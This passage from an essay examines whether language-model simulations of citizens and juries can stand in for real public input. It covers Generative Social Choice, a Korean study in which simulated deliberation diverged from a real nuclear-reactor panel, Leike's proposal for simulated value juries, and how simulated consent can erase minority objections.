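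*Generative Social Choice* (2023) gives language models a similar supporting role. A model writes statements meant to appeal to particular groups of participants and predicts how much each participant would agree with them. The aim is a short list of statements that represents everyone fairly, based on opinions written by real people.

The paper defines fairness by dividing the participants equally among the statements. If 3,000 residents take part and the list has five statements, each statement represents 600 residents. A list is unfair if a group of 600 residents would all rate a missing statement at or above a certain level, but each of them is assigned a statement they rate below that level. This protects large minorities from a list that repeats the majority's view five times, but not the 300 shopkeepers, who are too few to claim a statement of their own unless the list has at least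 ten.

In a trial about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, more than four in five people asked felt well represented by the resulting list of statements. The strict mathematical guarantee assumes that the model always writes the best statement and predicts ratings correctly. If the model mistakes 600 objectors for contented supporters, their statement will not appear on the list. But objectors who took part can at least read the list and complain that it left them out.

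### Simulating the discussion itself

Some proposals simulate the discussion as well as the votes. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* with six current models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. They first asked 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from national surveys. With GPT-6-sol, the share of a demographic group choosing a given position differed from the survey result by an average of 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the personas reproduced the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51.

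The researchers then put the personas in groups of six, with three on each side of a question, and had them debate for three rounds. The debates looked good, in that the agents gave reasons for both sides, became more responsive to each other, and often changed their positions.

But when each agent wrote its contributions without seeing anyone else's, the groups ended up with nearly the same split in five of the six models. Much of what looked like persuasion in the debates was therefore not caused by what other agents said. Agents changed sides far less often when a single added line reminded them of their starting position, whether or not that position was really theirs.

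Jang and colleagues also compared simulations with a real citizens' panel, which South Korea assembled in 2017 to consider whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after a three-day session. The researchers built 498 agents from real respondents' survey records. The agents' initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model. After the simulated discussions, the majority favored halting construction in simulations with all six models, whereas the real panel recommended resuming it.

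The simulations failed even though every model could name the panel's real recommendation when asked directly. The agents also paid less attention to an argument when it came from another participant than when it had no stated source. When a message presented the argument as something the agent had just written, 81% to 93% of agents changed sides.

The reconstruction was imperfect because the agents' profiles contained only five facts about each person, and the real panel had moderators and could question experts. Richer profiles might help, as they did in some of the digital-twin studies. But a council that read only the simulated transcripts would have found them reasonable and respectful, and had no hint that the outcome was wrong.

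Jang and colleagues suggest using such debates to collect arguments for people to consider, though they had no data to check whether the arguments matched those of real citizens. The council could do this at little risk. If a simulated debate raises the question of where ambulances will go, it doesn't matter whether 5% or 50% of residents would have thought of it.

Some political philosophers would keep even accurate language models out of formal democratic decisions. They argue that parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, not only for the decisions they produce. People who disagree deeply and have unequal power also need fair and transparent procedures to settle their conflicts. A resident who loses a vote can accept the result because she saw that her vote counted as much as anyone else's. If the council instead tells her that a model has already taken her opinion into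 account, she has to trust the model, the company that built it and the council that set it up.

The same philosophers see a better use for models in the informal discussion around decisions, where people look for information, find others with similar concerns and hold politicians to account. If a model explained the closure plan to a resident and helped her write an objection, the objection would still be hers. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* also looks beyond the vote. It describes civic life as taking responsibility with others for shared conditions, and argues that modern politics already produces decisions rather than citizens. Even if a model gave the council a better decision, residents could end up knowing less about how to run their town.

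### Learning society's values from simulated juries

The case for simulated discussion is stronger when the alternative is a few company employees deciding alone. A chatbot such as ChatGPT has to respond somehow when a user requests a racist joke or asks about abortion, and people who know the same facts disagree about how it should. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), Jan Leike, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, proposed a four-step process for letting wider society influence the rules for such responses.

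1. Collect questions about values that a chatbot has to deal with.
2. Recruit people with varied backgrounds to discuss them, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record the discussions.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a description of that person's background.
4. For each new question, simulate a discussion among people with different backgrounds and combine their conclusions into an answer.

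Leike preferred to describe each participant with a page or two about their upbringing, experiences and moral convictions rather than a list of demographic traits, the simplest kind of persona prompt, because people with the same traits often disagree. Leike also argued that the model could represent combinations of traits that no participant had. Evidence on intersectional personas casts doubt on this, since models often use one trait and ignore the others, but nobody has tested the exact system Leike described.

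The reason for simulating people is that a real citizens' panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so no company could convene one for each of millions of questions. Leike imagined a button beside each of ChatGPT's replies that a user could press to contest the reply. This would start a simulated panel, whose discussion the user could read or even join. If the panel disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to a human reviewer. Leike stressed that the system should not replace democratic institutions and that people should always take part in important decisions.

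The proposal lists several of its own weaknesses. A simulated panel loses part of the appeal of a real citizens' panel, which is that anyone could be chosen for it. The people whose discussions train the model have far more influence than everyone else. Pre-trained models contain harmful stereotypes, and it is hard to simulate someone changing their mind. If the panel reaches a terrible conclusion, the developers can look for a fault in the system, but no human panel member made the decision or can answer for it. Most people also wouldn't understand the technology, which makes the result harder to accept as legitimate.

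Leike thought the best test would be whether simulated panels reached the same decisions as real ones. The Korean reactor experiment was a test of this kind, and the simulations failed. But its agents relied on prompts, while Leike proposed training the model on recorded discussions, so the result casts doubt on the proposal but doesn't refute it.

Even if the simulation were perfect, the method of combining opinions could also silence minorities. In a simple majority vote, 51 people who mildly prefer one answer outvote 49 who care intensely about the other. Leike considered quadratic voting, in which people receive a budget of credits and each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. This lets a minority concentrate its votes on the issues it cares about. With simulated voters, however, the model has to predict accurately how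 strongly people feel as well as what they think.

Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* raises two objections that better simulation wouldn't answer. One is that the company running the system chooses the jury. If ordinary jurors gave answers that embarrassed the company, it might accept them or look for different jurors. The other is that a powerful AI could permanently fix in place the opinions that a dozen people held in one year. Leike proposed handling changes in opinion by recording new discussions and retraining the model, but the post raises the question of whether the original jurors would agree to such an update.

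Even so, a simulated panel might be better than having company staff write every rule themselves, if its transcripts are public and users can contest them. It would be most useful for finding chatbot replies that deserve review. It wouldn't give the company grounds to say that society had approved its rules.

### What flattening costs the objectors

Suppose the town council's rules require it to revise any plan that more than 25% of residents object to. In reality, 30% of residents, or 900 people, object to closing the high street. The council consults its model instead of the residents and gets a figure of 5%, or 150 people, so the plan goes ahead without a revision.

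The model correctly predicted that a majority supported the plan. It might also have been right about three-quarters of individual residents, if the 150 it counted as objectors really objected and it counted everyone else as a supporter. Under a simple majority rule, its error would not have changed the outcome. Flattening does the most damage when a rule protects a minority, because such rules depend on the minority's size.

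A much smaller error would also have cancelled the revision. In the earlier formula for how training can narrow a split, a power of about 3.5 turns 30% into 5%, but a power of 1.3 is enough to bring 30% just below the 25% threshold. A model could therefore look almost perfect in an accuracy test and still remove the objectors' right to a revision.

The objectors would have trouble noticing this. When a council loses 750 letters, the people who wrote them can ask what happened, but when a council uses a model instead, there are no letter writers to ask. The officer who reports the 5% also has little reason to question the figure, because it spares them the work of redrawing the plan.

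A random sample of 340 residents would solve most of the problem. If all of them answered, there would be about a 98% chance that more than 25% of the sample objected. The council could also let residents force a revision by petition, regardless of the model's output. But it shouldn't use a simulation to decide that too few people object, because that takes a right away from people without asking them.

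### People nobody would otherwise ask

Many councils don't listen to residents, but the argument so far has compared a proxy with a council that does. A nurse who works nights may never attend a meeting or answer a pollster's call. Someone who moved to the town last month may not know that the street is about to close, and may not read English well enough to follow the notice. Without a model, they probably have no influence on the decision. If the council learns from a simulated nurse that the closure would cut off the only bus at six in the morning, and moves the stop, the real nurse is better off. Her right to speak for herself seems a poor reason for the council to ignore the problem.

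This is a good reply, and Alcoff's point about silence supports it. Refusing to use a model doesn't give the nurse a voice, and it may leave the decision to the retired homeowners who come to every meeting.

But the people councils fail to reach are often those models predict badly, such as people on low incomes in Ratto's comparison. If the council has never spoken to anyone on night shifts, it also can't check the model's answers about them. The simulated nurse might never mention the bus and instead complain about exhaustion and underfunding, because people write a lot about nurses in those terms.

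The council can use this reply without accepting the whole argument for proxies if it treats simulated objections differently from simulated consent. If a model generates a possible objection, the council can check it by looking at the bus timetable or phoning the hospital, and loses only an hour if the objection turns out to be imaginary. But the council should not record that night workers agree because a model predicts they have no objection, since a mistake could leave them without a way to get to work. Checking simulated objections also leaves the council less time for real grievances, and an opponent of the plan could generate thousands of them in an afternoon.

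Some people can't be asked, such as small children and the residents of fifty years from now. Using a model to represent them doesn't replace anyone's participation, but future residents can't correct it, so somebody alive today has to take responsibility for what it contributes. The council could ask the nurse, though, by putting a note through her door with the simulated objection, a phone number and a question about whether the model got it right. If she rings back to say that she drives to work but can't sleep through the roadworks, the council should delete the simulated objection and record hers.
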